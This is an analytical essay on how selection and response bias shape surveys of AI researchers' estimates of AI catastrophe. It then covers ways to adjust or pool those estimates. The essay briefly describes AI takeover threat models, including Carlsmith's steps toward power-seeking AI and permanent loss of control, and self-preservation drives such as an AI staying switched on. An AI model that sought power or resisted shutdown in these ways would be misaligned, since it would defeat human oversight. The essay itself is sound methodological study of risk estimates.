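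Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, apparently the same one, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. This is compatible with AI Impacts' finding that half of its 2024 respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, because a person can think a disaster 10 percent likely and still worry more about problems that have already arrived.

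AI Impacts' respondents rank their concerns in a similar order. In 2024, 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. The 3 percent doesn't show that AI Impacts attracted an unusually worried sample, because the same people might have produced both results.

Noemi Dreksler and colleagues had a response rate of 6.2 percent when they asked AI researchers about the possibility of subjective experience in AI systems. Grace's rate of 10 to 15 percent is higher than either team's, but still low enough to allow a response ratio well above 3.

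Baobao Zhang's 2019 survey, with a median of 2 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes, is the closest comparison, though Grace describes its question as "similar but non-identical". Fewer than half of Zhang's respondents gave 5 percent or more, compared with 58 percent of Grace's in 2023. If wording and date made no difference, correcting for a response ratio 1.4 times as large in Grace's survey would bring her median below 5 percent, and the ratio would need to be somewhat larger to bring it to 2 percent. The gap is therefore about what one would expect if Grace's invitation attracted slightly more worried people than Zhang's, or if Zhang's attracted slightly too few.

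Response rates do not explain the differences between the surveys' median probabilities of catastrophe. Grace's 2016 survey had a response rate of about 21 percent and a median of 5 percent, while Zhang's 2019 survey had a response rate of 20 percent and a median of 2 percent. Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys had response rates of 17 and 15 percent, and both had medians of 5 percent. If low response rates pushed the median up, the 2016 and 2019 medians should have been similar.

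Christiano argued that non-response distorts comparisons over time less, because a constant bias cancels out. This is true only if the response ratio stays the same from one round to the next. The share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, while ChatGPT and two public letters on AI risk were making the subject famous. If opinions did not change, the response ratio must have been 1.5 times as large in 2022 as in 2023. The high dropout rate in 2022 could account for part of that difference.

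From 2023 to 2024, the share of respondents giving at least 10 percent on the extinction questions rose from 47 to 51 percent, while the response rate fell from 15 to 10 percent. A small change in who responded could have caused the whole rise. Suppose that 47 percent of invitees were worried in both years, meaning they would have given at least 10 percent, and that worried and unworried invitees both responded at 15 percent in 2023. If 10.9 percent of the worried invitees and 9.2 percent of the unworried ones responded in 2024, the overall response rate would be 10 percent and the worried share of respondents 51 percent. The ratio of the worried group's response rate to the unworried group's would have risen from 1 to 1.17.

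The share of respondents who would feel most optimistic if AI progress were "much slower" changed more between those two rounds, rising from 5 to 9 percent. Selection alone could explain this only if supporters of a sharp slowdown became nearly twice as likely to answer relative to everyone else. That is possible, since committed people may be the last to stop filling in surveys, but a real change of opinion seems at least as likely.

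### How wording compares with response bias

AI Impacts assigns question wordings to respondents at random, so nonresponse affects each version equally, and any difference in the answers must come from the wording or from chance. In 2023, the share of respondents giving a probability of at least 10 percent ranged from 41 to 51 percent across the three extinction questions, and was 38 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes. A response ratio of 1.5 would also turn a true 41 percent into a reported 51 percent. Changing a few words in the question therefore moves the result about as much as the largest response bias likely from the evidence.

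Part of this difference is reasonable, since one question has a 100-year limit and should get lower answers. But the highest figure came from the loss-of-control question, which logically should not get higher answers than the general one.

Questions about dates show the same sensitivity. Half of the 2023 respondents gave the probability that machines would outperform people at every task within a fixed number of years, and their answers implied a 50 percent chance after 34 years. The other half gave the number of years until a fixed probability, and their answers implied a 50 percent chance after 17 years. The gap between the 50 percent dates for every task and for every occupation persisted in 2024, when, according to Portfolio, the dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

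The most extreme case is the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with college graduates, in which the form of the question changed their estimates of existential risk. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports a median of 5 percent among respondents who answered with a percentage. Among those who saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

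No plausible difference in response rates could move a mean that far. If the unworried people invited to a survey average 0.1 percent and the worried ones 20 percent, and only one in a thousand is worried, the average across everyone invited is about 0.12 percent. It can't fall below 0.1 percent however few are worried. The form of a question can change the answers themselves, whereas selection only changes how much each answer counts.

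The 1 in 15 million figure is not necessarily more accurate, because the examples of rare events may have lowered answers just as a scale from 0 to 100 may raise them. An experiment with four groups could separate the two influences by including or omitting the examples and asking for answers either in percentages or as "1 in X". If the examples account for most of the difference, a further experiment could test whether examples of likelier disasters raise the answers.

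The article that reports these medians uses them to criticize another of the institute's questions, about how fast AI will progress by 2030. One of the institute's researchers replied that the two cases differ, because the extinction result concerns the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities, while "framing" usually refers to how a question is phrased. The researcher agreed that framing always matters and said the institute was testing for it in its expert panel.

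The argument about progress also exposed a problem with how the institute had reported an answer. It had described three scenarios for 2030 and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. The average for the "rapid" scenario was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But the question did not measure how likely panellists thought a scenario was. A panellist who is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of colleagues will choose a scenario and one who is 99 percent sure would both answer 30. The report would therefore have been wrong even if every panellist had answered in full. After readers objected, the institute changed it in December 2025 to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

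Christiano thought that something similar limits what AI Impacts' surveys can show. In his view, a typical machine learning researcher has not thought very seriously about the effects of AI but intuitively finds a range of bad outcomes plausible, and this complicates the results more than non-response does. People without a settled estimate have to make one up while reading the question, so the wording influences them more than it influences people who already have a number in mind. A perfect response rate would probably have added more people without a settled estimate.

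## Whether worry leads people into AI safety or the field makes them worried

AI safety researchers usually give higher estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe than other AI researchers. They may have entered the field because they already expected a catastrophe, or they may have started with ordinary views and grown worried because of what they learned.

Self-selection and a change of mind after joining can produce the same average. In the example of 1,000 machine learning graduates, the 28 who entered AI safety averaged 14.9 percent purely because of who joined. A survey would find the same figure if 28 typical graduates had joined with an average of 5.6 percent and years of research had raised it to 14.9. If the difference comes only from who joined, an outsider learns nothing about AI from it and should discount the 14.9 percent to 5.6. If the 28 changed their minds after studying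 the question closely, an outsider has a reason to move towards their estimate, provided that evidence, not the company of worried colleagues, persuaded them.

A real field will probably contain some of each. The gap between the field and outsiders has three parts:

F − O = (J − O) + (J′ − J) + (F − J′)

Suppose outsiders put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5 percent on average, while everyone who ever joined the field averaged 12 percent on the day they joined. Today those same people, including the ones who have left, average 14 percent, and those still in the field average 16. The gap between people in the field and outsiders is then 11 points. Who joined accounts for 7 of them, the departure of less worried people for 2, and people changing their minds after joining for the other 2. Only those last 2 points could give an outsider a reason to become more worried.

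To tell whether worry leads people into AI safety or the field makes them worried, researchers would have to record people's estimates before they join and keep surveying those who leave. No published survey of the field appears to have done either. Asking staff what they used to think is a poor substitute, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

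Researchers have presented arguments about AI risk to people outside the field to see how much their estimates change. For this to work, they have to count everyone who heard the arguments. Suppose 100 students who each put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5 percent read the same book about it. Ten raise their estimates to 30 percent and join the field, and the other 90 stay at 5. All ten can truthfully report that the arguments changed their minds, but the average estimate among all 100 students rose only from 5 to 7.5 percent. This average change is the better guide to how persuasive the arguments are.

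### Surveys of people in the field

In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran an anonymous survey in which 44 respondents gave a median probability of 30 percent to a drastically worse future. He had invited about 117 people, and 38 percent responded. The invitees came from his own institute, OpenAI, DeepMind and a few other organisations, and included people who had recently left OpenAI. Bensinger warned that some people's views may have made them more or less likely to respond, and he advised against drawing strong conclusions.

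Response bias alone would not change the results much. About 40 of the 44 respondents gave an estimate of at least 10 percent. If people with such estimates were twice as likely to answer as the others, the share among everyone invited would still be 83 percent instead of 91. The institute's own staff gave a mean estimate of 80 percent, but excluding them and the respondents who named no employer lowers the median only to 26 percent.

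The survey also showed that the field is less uniform than Bensinger had thought. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see a greater than 10 percent chance of a permanent and drastic loss of future value because the research community failed to solve technical safety problems. Four years later, 11 of the 19 respondents in that group, or 58 percent, did. Evidently neither entering AI safety nor working in it for years guarantees a high estimate.

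Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett ran the other anonymous survey. In August 2020 they invited 135 researchers at safety and governance organisations, of whom 75 (56 percent) replied, and the median estimate was 10 percent. Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the results, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, gives a median of about 5 percent for the next 50 years and individual estimates from 0.1 to 100 percent. It describes the respondents as people who were already concerned and had dedicated their careers to the problem. That is a reasonable guess, but Carlier and his co-authors did not ask whether the concern or the career came first.

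Survey respondents estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if people in effective altruism and related movements did no more work on AI safety and governance. The median answer was about 25 percent. Respondents seem to have thought this work cuts the risk by more than half. That belief gives people a strong reason to join the field, but people already in the field also have a strong motive to believe it.

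### People recruited in other ways

If worried people are the ones who enter AI safety, experts recruited more broadly should give lower figures. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people, among them AI experts and superforecasters, forecast the dangers of the coming century, including AI, nuclear war and disease (Karger et al., 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, far below the medians in the two surveys of the field, although extinction is a narrower outcome than the ones Bensinger and Carlier asked about. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the AI experts gave 12 percent and the superforecasters 2.13 percent.

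The tournament's experts were subject to selection. They included well-published AI researchers, but also researchers from think tanks that study existential risk. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every possible cause of extinction, although the gap was widest for AI. This would happen if specialists in each danger had chosen it because they took it seriously, but also if they knew something that generalists did not.

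By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. On AI, however, everyone had expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were furthest off, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters expected an AI system to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The experts seem to have learned something about the speed of AI progress, though the 38 resolved questions don't settle whether fast progress will kill people.

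In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, as well as superforecasters and members of the public, how they expected AI to affect the United States over the next 20 years. Most of the experts have presumably built their careers on something other than AI risk. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5 percent of them expected a positive impact, compared with 69.8 percent of the superforecasters and 42 percent of the public. Expertise in AI does not seem to make people gloomy about it in general, though a panellist could expect a positive impact and still put the chance of extinction at 10 percent.

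Experts and superforecasters also agreed closely on how much AI would matter by 2040. Experts gave a 35 percent chance that it would rank with electricity, 24 percent with agriculture and 11 percent with the rise of humans, while superforecasters gave 34, 23 and 8.5 percent. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts had given a probability of extinction nearly eight times as high as the superforecasters'. If the people in the two studies are similar, much of that disagreement must be about how dangerous a very powerful technology would be, rather than how powerful AI will become.

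Members of the public have mostly had no reason to choose a side, but their answers vary too much with the question to serve as a baseline. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults in 2024 to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, and weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, vote and other characteristics. Only 9 percent named AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. When the polling company YouGov offered people a list in 2023, 17 percent picked AI.

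Rethink Priorities had also asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The median was about 15 percent, although the most common answer was about 1 percent. This median was higher than the 10 percent from Carlier's safety and governance researchers, even though their figure covered a broader outcome with no deadline, probably because many people who had never considered the question gave rough answers. The public in the 2022 tournament gave a median of only 2 percent for the same event by the same date. Depending on which public survey is used for comparison, AI safety specialists appear either much more worried than ordinary people or slightly less.

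### Months of argument

The tournament also tested whether outsiders change their minds when they hear the specialists' case. Between June and October 2022, its organisers put experts and superforecasters in teams and paid them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The plan, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead both groups to the same good predictions, but the groups barely moved towards each other.

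The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that they could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant who was worried about AI admitted that he had half forgotten that some smart people considered recent advances mostly hype, and that he had not been ready to explain why he disagreed.

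The institute therefore ran a more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of AI extinction below 1 percent in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned participants and some of the sceptics' reading.

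Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side in which both had to summarise the other's view. By the end, they could do this well. The table shows their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

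| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 5 | 4 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0 | 6 |

One more sceptic raised an estimate, but only to correct a typing error. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which closed less than a thousandth of the 24.9-point gap between the groups' medians, and their mean fell. In relative terms, both medians moved by a fifth, as the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was still 167 times the sceptics', down from 250 times.

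The debate itself explains little of the fall in the concerned group's estimates. Three of the six who lowered theirs said governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth had decided that some AI takeovers would stop short of an existential catastrophe. The sixth gave no reason.

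If the arguments that circulate in AI safety were enough to raise an open-minded person's estimate from 0.1 to 25 percent, 80 hours of them should have had some effect on the sceptics. That counts against the idea that specialists are worried simply because they have heard the arguments. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose the sceptics because they had already considered the question in 2022 and given a low answer. An undecided person might have moved further.

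Disagreement also often persists when scholars run a joint study with their opponents. Of those who described such projects in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent said somebody had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. The failure to converge on AI is therefore weak evidence that either side's arguments are bad.

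The two groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability of at least one very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years was 40 percent among the concerned and 30 percent among the sceptics. They differed most over speed. The concerned participants' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

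Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to differences in general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants gave such reasoning more weight and pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

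If temperament matters this much, AI safety may attract people who respond strongly to abstract arguments, even if they have no opinion about AI when they first hear them. Someone like this might join at 5 percent and reach 25 percent within a year. The formula would count this as a change of mind after joining, but a typical outsider who read the same papers would hardly move. The field would have made its members more worried, but their average estimate would still be a poor guide for everyone else.

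### One evening at Harvard

A 2026 study comes closer to showing how newcomers react. On 11 March, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes at a public book event at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes.

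In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched answers to the same anonymous questionnaire from before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. The main question used AI Impacts' wording about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

The median was already in the 40 to 60 percent range before the talk and rose to the 60 to 80 percent range after it, a move of one range out of the seven that respondents could choose from. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

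| How much people had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book whose title predicts the death of everyone. Before the talk, 93 percent of the matched respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The 12-point rise among people who knew little therefore applies to newcomers who were already inclined to listen. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some respondents may also have felt that a higher answer was expected after the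 talk, and no later survey checked whether the change lasted.

The average rise could also be exaggerated because 40 of the 129 respondents answered only the first questionnaire. If none of those 40 had changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 would have been 4.4 points.

The answers from before the talk also bear on whether the field makes people worried. If learning about AI risk raises people's estimates, attendees who knew a lot about it should have given higher estimates than those who knew little. Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between knowledge and estimates. But the talk's title may have attracted newcomers only if they were already worried, and well-informed people whatever they thought. The newcomers in the room would then have been more worried than newcomers in general, which could hide an effect of knowledge.

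Taken at face value, the Harvard results suggest that people's first encounter with the arguments affects them most and that later ones add little. Most people have that first encounter before they apply for a job in AI safety, perhaps through a book or a podcast. Their estimates would then be high on the day they joined and change little afterwards. It would look as if worry had led them into the field, even though the field's arguments had caused the worry. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask people for estimates before they had read anything on the subject.

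### Who knows the vocabulary

Another way to look for the effect of learning is to ask whether people who know more about AI safety are more worried. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with concepts such as "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

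Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, one of AI safety's basic ideas, or had heard only the name. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Among people who knew "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

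Familiarity with AI safety concepts correlated only weakly with respondents' views. The strongest correlation, between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the idea that we can always turn an AI off, was 0.30, so familiarity accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in answers. Familiarity was almost unrelated to agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a view shared by 77 percent of all respondents.

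A correlation between worry and familiarity with AI safety concepts cannot show which came first, since worried people are also more likely to look the concepts up. Respondents can also accept an idea without knowing its name, since 51 percent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

The way Field recruited safety researchers could have produced a correlation even without either process. Most came from ERA, a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Fellows presumably apply because they care about the risk, and they learn the vocabulary while they are there. Suppose that 100 other experts show no link between familiarity and worry, but 10 safety researchers are 2 standard deviations more familiar with the concepts and 1.5 standard deviations more worried. The correlation across all 110 would then be about 0.2, a large part of the correlation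 Field found.

Field also ran an experiment that randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, which made it possible to test whether reading such texts causes concern. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, including a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Agreement with the nine statements moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming texts had about the same effect as the news article.

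This agrees with the 2023 study of sceptics, but only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. If individual changes varied by about one point on the five-point scale, the margin of error on the difference between two texts would be about 0.6 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of years of work in the field.

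### The parallel with philosophers of religion

Philosophers have argued about a similar pattern in their own discipline. In a 2009 survey of academic philosophers, about seven in ten specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about one in seven philosophers overall. A believer could say that those who study the arguments for God most closely find them convincing, while a sceptic could reply that believers are more likely to choose to study them.

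The philosopher Helen De Cruz asked specialists in the philosophy of religion about their earlier beliefs and how they had come to the subject. Many described a faith that they had held before they studied it. Those whose views had changed had moved away from theism somewhat more often than towards it. The specialists' theism therefore mostly reflects who enters the field, and if anything the arguments seem to have reduced it a little. The results depend on respondents' memories and on who chose to reply, but people are unlikely to misremember having grown up in a church.

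The case shows that a large majority among able and sincere specialists can result mainly from who joined the field. It doesn't show that this has happened in AI safety. Most religious people acquire their faith in childhood, long before they could assess a philosophical proof of God's existence, but people usually meet the idea of AI catastrophe as an argument, often the same one that specialists study. An estimate that someone held before joining the field may therefore already rest on reasons that an outsider should consider.

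AI safety specialists' estimates should therefore probably be discounted less than the theism of philosophers of religion. Some discount still seems right, because the arguments shifted the views of a receptive audience at Harvard but had almost no effect on the sceptics in 2023 or on Field's readers. People who join the field probably come from the receptive group, and the rest of the public may not be like them.

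A fellowship in AI safety could easily test this. Its application form could ask for a probability of AI catastrophe and how much the applicant had read about the subject. A year later, the fellowship could ask all the applicants again, whether or not it had accepted them. If the two groups started with similar estimates and only the fellows' rose, the field would have made them more worried. If applicants who had read almost nothing already gave 20 percent, and a year in the field left that figure unchanged, the worry would have come first.

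## Whether scale estimates should be adjusted, and how

Someone comparing AI with other dangers needs a probability now, long before a fellowship could run such a test. They can use a reported figure unadjusted, apply a fixed discount, reweight a survey, pool the estimates of several groups, or set the figures aside and judge the arguments directly. Depending on the method, the same published material can give a probability above 13 percent or below 1 percent.

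### Using the reported figure

The simplest choice is to use a published number unadjusted, such as the median of 10 percent from AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Anyone can check it, and the estimator's own opinions have little influence on it. This choice is easiest to defend for a survey of conference authors. A response ratio of 1.5, about the highest that the evidence for the 2023 round supports, would lower the 2024 mean across the three extinction questions only from 18.2 to 15.2 percent.

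Leaving estimates unadjusted is much harder to defend when they come from a list of safety researchers, since worry about AI is part of why people enter that field. Using a published figure unchanged also requires judgment. Choosing the 2024 mean instead of the median nearly doubles the estimate, a bigger change than any likely response bias would justify.

### A fixed discount

An employee of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, once described "defer[ring] at a discount" to people who know a lot about AI and give high estimates. The employee found their arguments persuasive and arrived at a probability lower than theirs but still middling, then reduced it to about 5 percent because of concerns about social pressure in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI safety circles.

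This approach uses what specialists know without taking their numbers at face value, but nobody can say how large the discount should be, and the employee did not name one. A reader suspected that the 5 percent only meant "can't rule it out", because people who reason this way hardly ever end up at 0.1 or 0.001 percent. Some survey answers may mean the same thing.

A widely known discount could also lead specialists to inflate their estimates. If listeners halve every number, a researcher who believes the probability is 20 percent has to say 40 to be understood, and anyone who takes the 40 literally is misled. The employee raised this possibility, but the reader saw no sign of it.

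Halving is a larger correction than response bias alone would justify. For AI Impacts' 2024 mean to be double the true value, worried researchers would have to be about four times as likely to answer as unworried ones, assuming, as before, that people with estimates below 10 percent averaged 3 percent. For safety researchers, halving may be too small a correction. In the invented example of 1,000 graduates, self-selection into the field alone raised the average estimate from 5.6 to 14.9 percent, a factor of 2.7.

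For high estimates, it also matters whether the discount applies to the probability or to the odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not). Halving 90 percent gives 45 percent, so a very likely catastrophe becomes less likely than not. Halving the odds of 9 to 1 gives 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent. For an estimate of 10 percent, the two methods give nearly the same result, 5 and 5.3 percent.

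### Reweighting a survey

If a survey team knows that some groups answered less often than others, it can count those groups' answers more heavily. Each respondent's weight is 1 divided by their group's response rate, so an answer from a group where 10 percent responded stands for 10 invited people, compared with 5 where 20 percent responded. Pollsters do this routinely, and it assumes only that non-respondents think like respondents from the same group.

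Reweighting AI Impacts' 2023 survey would change little. Some of the groups that answered less often gave similar estimates, and the others would probably shift the average only slightly, and in opposite directions.

Weighting helps only when it uses a trait that is linked to people's answers and that the team knows for everyone invited. How much people had thought about smarter-than-human machines is linked to their answers, but no public record shows it for people who ignored the email. Suppose the team had learned that people with a particular interest in the subject made up 5 percent of invitees, compared with 10.3 percent of respondents. If those people averaged 40 percent (the invented figure used before) and everyone else 13.5 percent, reweighting would lower the 2023 mean from 16.2 to 14.8 percent.

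Weighting also cannot account for people who were never in the sampling frame, such as company engineers who do not publish. If a few respondents are weighted to represent a large group, one unusual answer can shift the overall estimate.

### Pooling groups with different selection

Safety researchers probably include too many worried people, while superforecasters may include slightly too few, because some have moved to safety work. Combining the two groups' estimates might partly cancel these errors.

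Suppose safety researchers say 30 percent, AI authors 10 percent and superforecasters 0.4 percent. These inputs are illustrative, but they are close to the medians of Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, AI Impacts' 2024 survey and the 2022 forecasting tournament. The arithmetic mean is

(30 + 10 + 0.4) / 3 = 13.5 percent

The other common method is the geometric mean of odds. The odds are 0.429, 0.111 and 0.004. The cube root of their product gives pooled odds of 0.0576, and dividing that by 1.0576 gives a probability of 5.4 percent. The table shows the results when the estimator also halves the safety researchers' figure to allow for selection.

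| Pooling rule | Inputs of 30%, 10% and 0.4% | Inputs of 15%, 10% and 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.4% | 4.1% |

Halving the most selected group's figure divides the arithmetic mean by 1.6 and the geometric result by 1.3. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric rule divides the estimate by 2.5 without the halving and by 2.1 with it. The choice of pooling rule therefore changes the estimate more than the discount does, although people argue far more about the discount.

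The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the three groups is right and considers each equally likely to be, because the overall probability is then exactly the average. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks each group has part of the evidence. It also gives the same answer whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. If evidence doubles every group's odds, the pooled odds double too. With the arithmetic mean, doubling each group's odds before averaging gives 21.7 percent, while doubling the odds of the original 13.5 percent average gives 23.7 percent.

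The geometric rule is extremely sensitive to low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad has put the risk of AI extinction by 2070 at 0.00002 percent. If his figure replaced the superforecasters' 0.4 percent, the arithmetic mean would barely change, at 13.3 percent, while the geometric result would fall to 0.2 percent. A single estimate of zero would make it zero. Some of the 88 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did answer exactly 0, and the highest of their other answers was about 100 billion times the lowest. Pooling group medians avoids the problem, but pooling individual answers requires a rule for the zeros.

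Both rules also depend on how the estimator groups people. Splitting the safety researchers into company staff and nonprofit staff, each at 30 percent, raises the arithmetic mean to 17.6 percent and the geometric mean to 8.7 percent, even though no one's estimate has changed.

The three groups also did not estimate the same event. The superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, while the other two groups considered broader outcomes with no deadline. The AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did answer the same question, and pooling their medians of 3 and 0.38 percent gives 1.7 percent by the arithmetic rule and 1.1 percent by the geometric one. These figures cover only extinction, so anyone who also cares about permanent disempowerment would need to add something for it.

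### Judging the arguments directly

An estimator can also ignore what other people say and assess the case for catastrophe step by step. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* summarises the best-known attempt, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that arrived at roughly 5 percent by 2070. He multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

- 65 percent that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform humans at important tasks
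- 80 percent that people have strong incentives to build them
- 40 percent that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use
- 65 percent that some of the unsafe ones seek power in ways that do great damage
- 40 percent that this grows until humanity permanently loses control
- 95 percent that the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe

The six numbers multiply to 5.1 percent. A critic can dispute any one of them, which is impossible with a survey median, and the result is not affected by nonresponse.

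This option appeals to people who doubt that the surveys measure a belief at all. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* includes the objection that most machine learning researchers have no mental state resembling a probability of AI catastrophe. They may dismiss the idea for lack of evidence. If so, weighting or discounting their survey answers cannot turn them into considered opinions.

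Multiplying steps has its own bias, which critics call the "multiple-stage fallacy". People give each step a cautious probability and overlook other routes to the same outcome, so the product comes out too low. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by a tenth of its value would increase his estimate from 5.1 to 8.3 percent. A year after the report, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

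Selection also affects which arguments exist. More people work full time on finding reasons to worry about AI than on finding reasons to relax, so the literature is lopsided. Bensinger and others reply that this matters little in a debate this old, because even ten times as much effort on one side makes less difference when people are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. But careful readers still reach very different conclusions, as the sceptics and the concerned participants did after their eight weeks of debate in 2023. One person's reading of the arguments therefore gives a noisy estimate, and that person may also have chosen the subject out of worry.

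### The optimizer's curse

People usually use scale estimates to rank problems, and ranking creates a bias that even a perfect survey would not remove. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it turns out worse than estimated on average, because the highest estimate has more often than not benefited from luck. This holds even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning equally likely to err upward or downward by the same amounts. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives everyday examples, such as second dates that are less exciting than the first.

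In their simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

The bias shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. When they are 1 apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 percent of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. When the true values are 3 apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 98 percent of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

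The remedy in Smith and Winkler's paper is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before making it:

corrected value = α × V + (1 − α) × μ, where α = 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²)

V is the estimate, μ is the prior expectation for options of that kind, σ_error is the typical size of the errors, and σ_true is how much the options truly differ. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, applies the formula to imaginary charities whose true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives. If the errors have a standard deviation of 50, α is 0.8, and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. If their standard deviation is 200, α is 0.2, and the estimate becomes 50.

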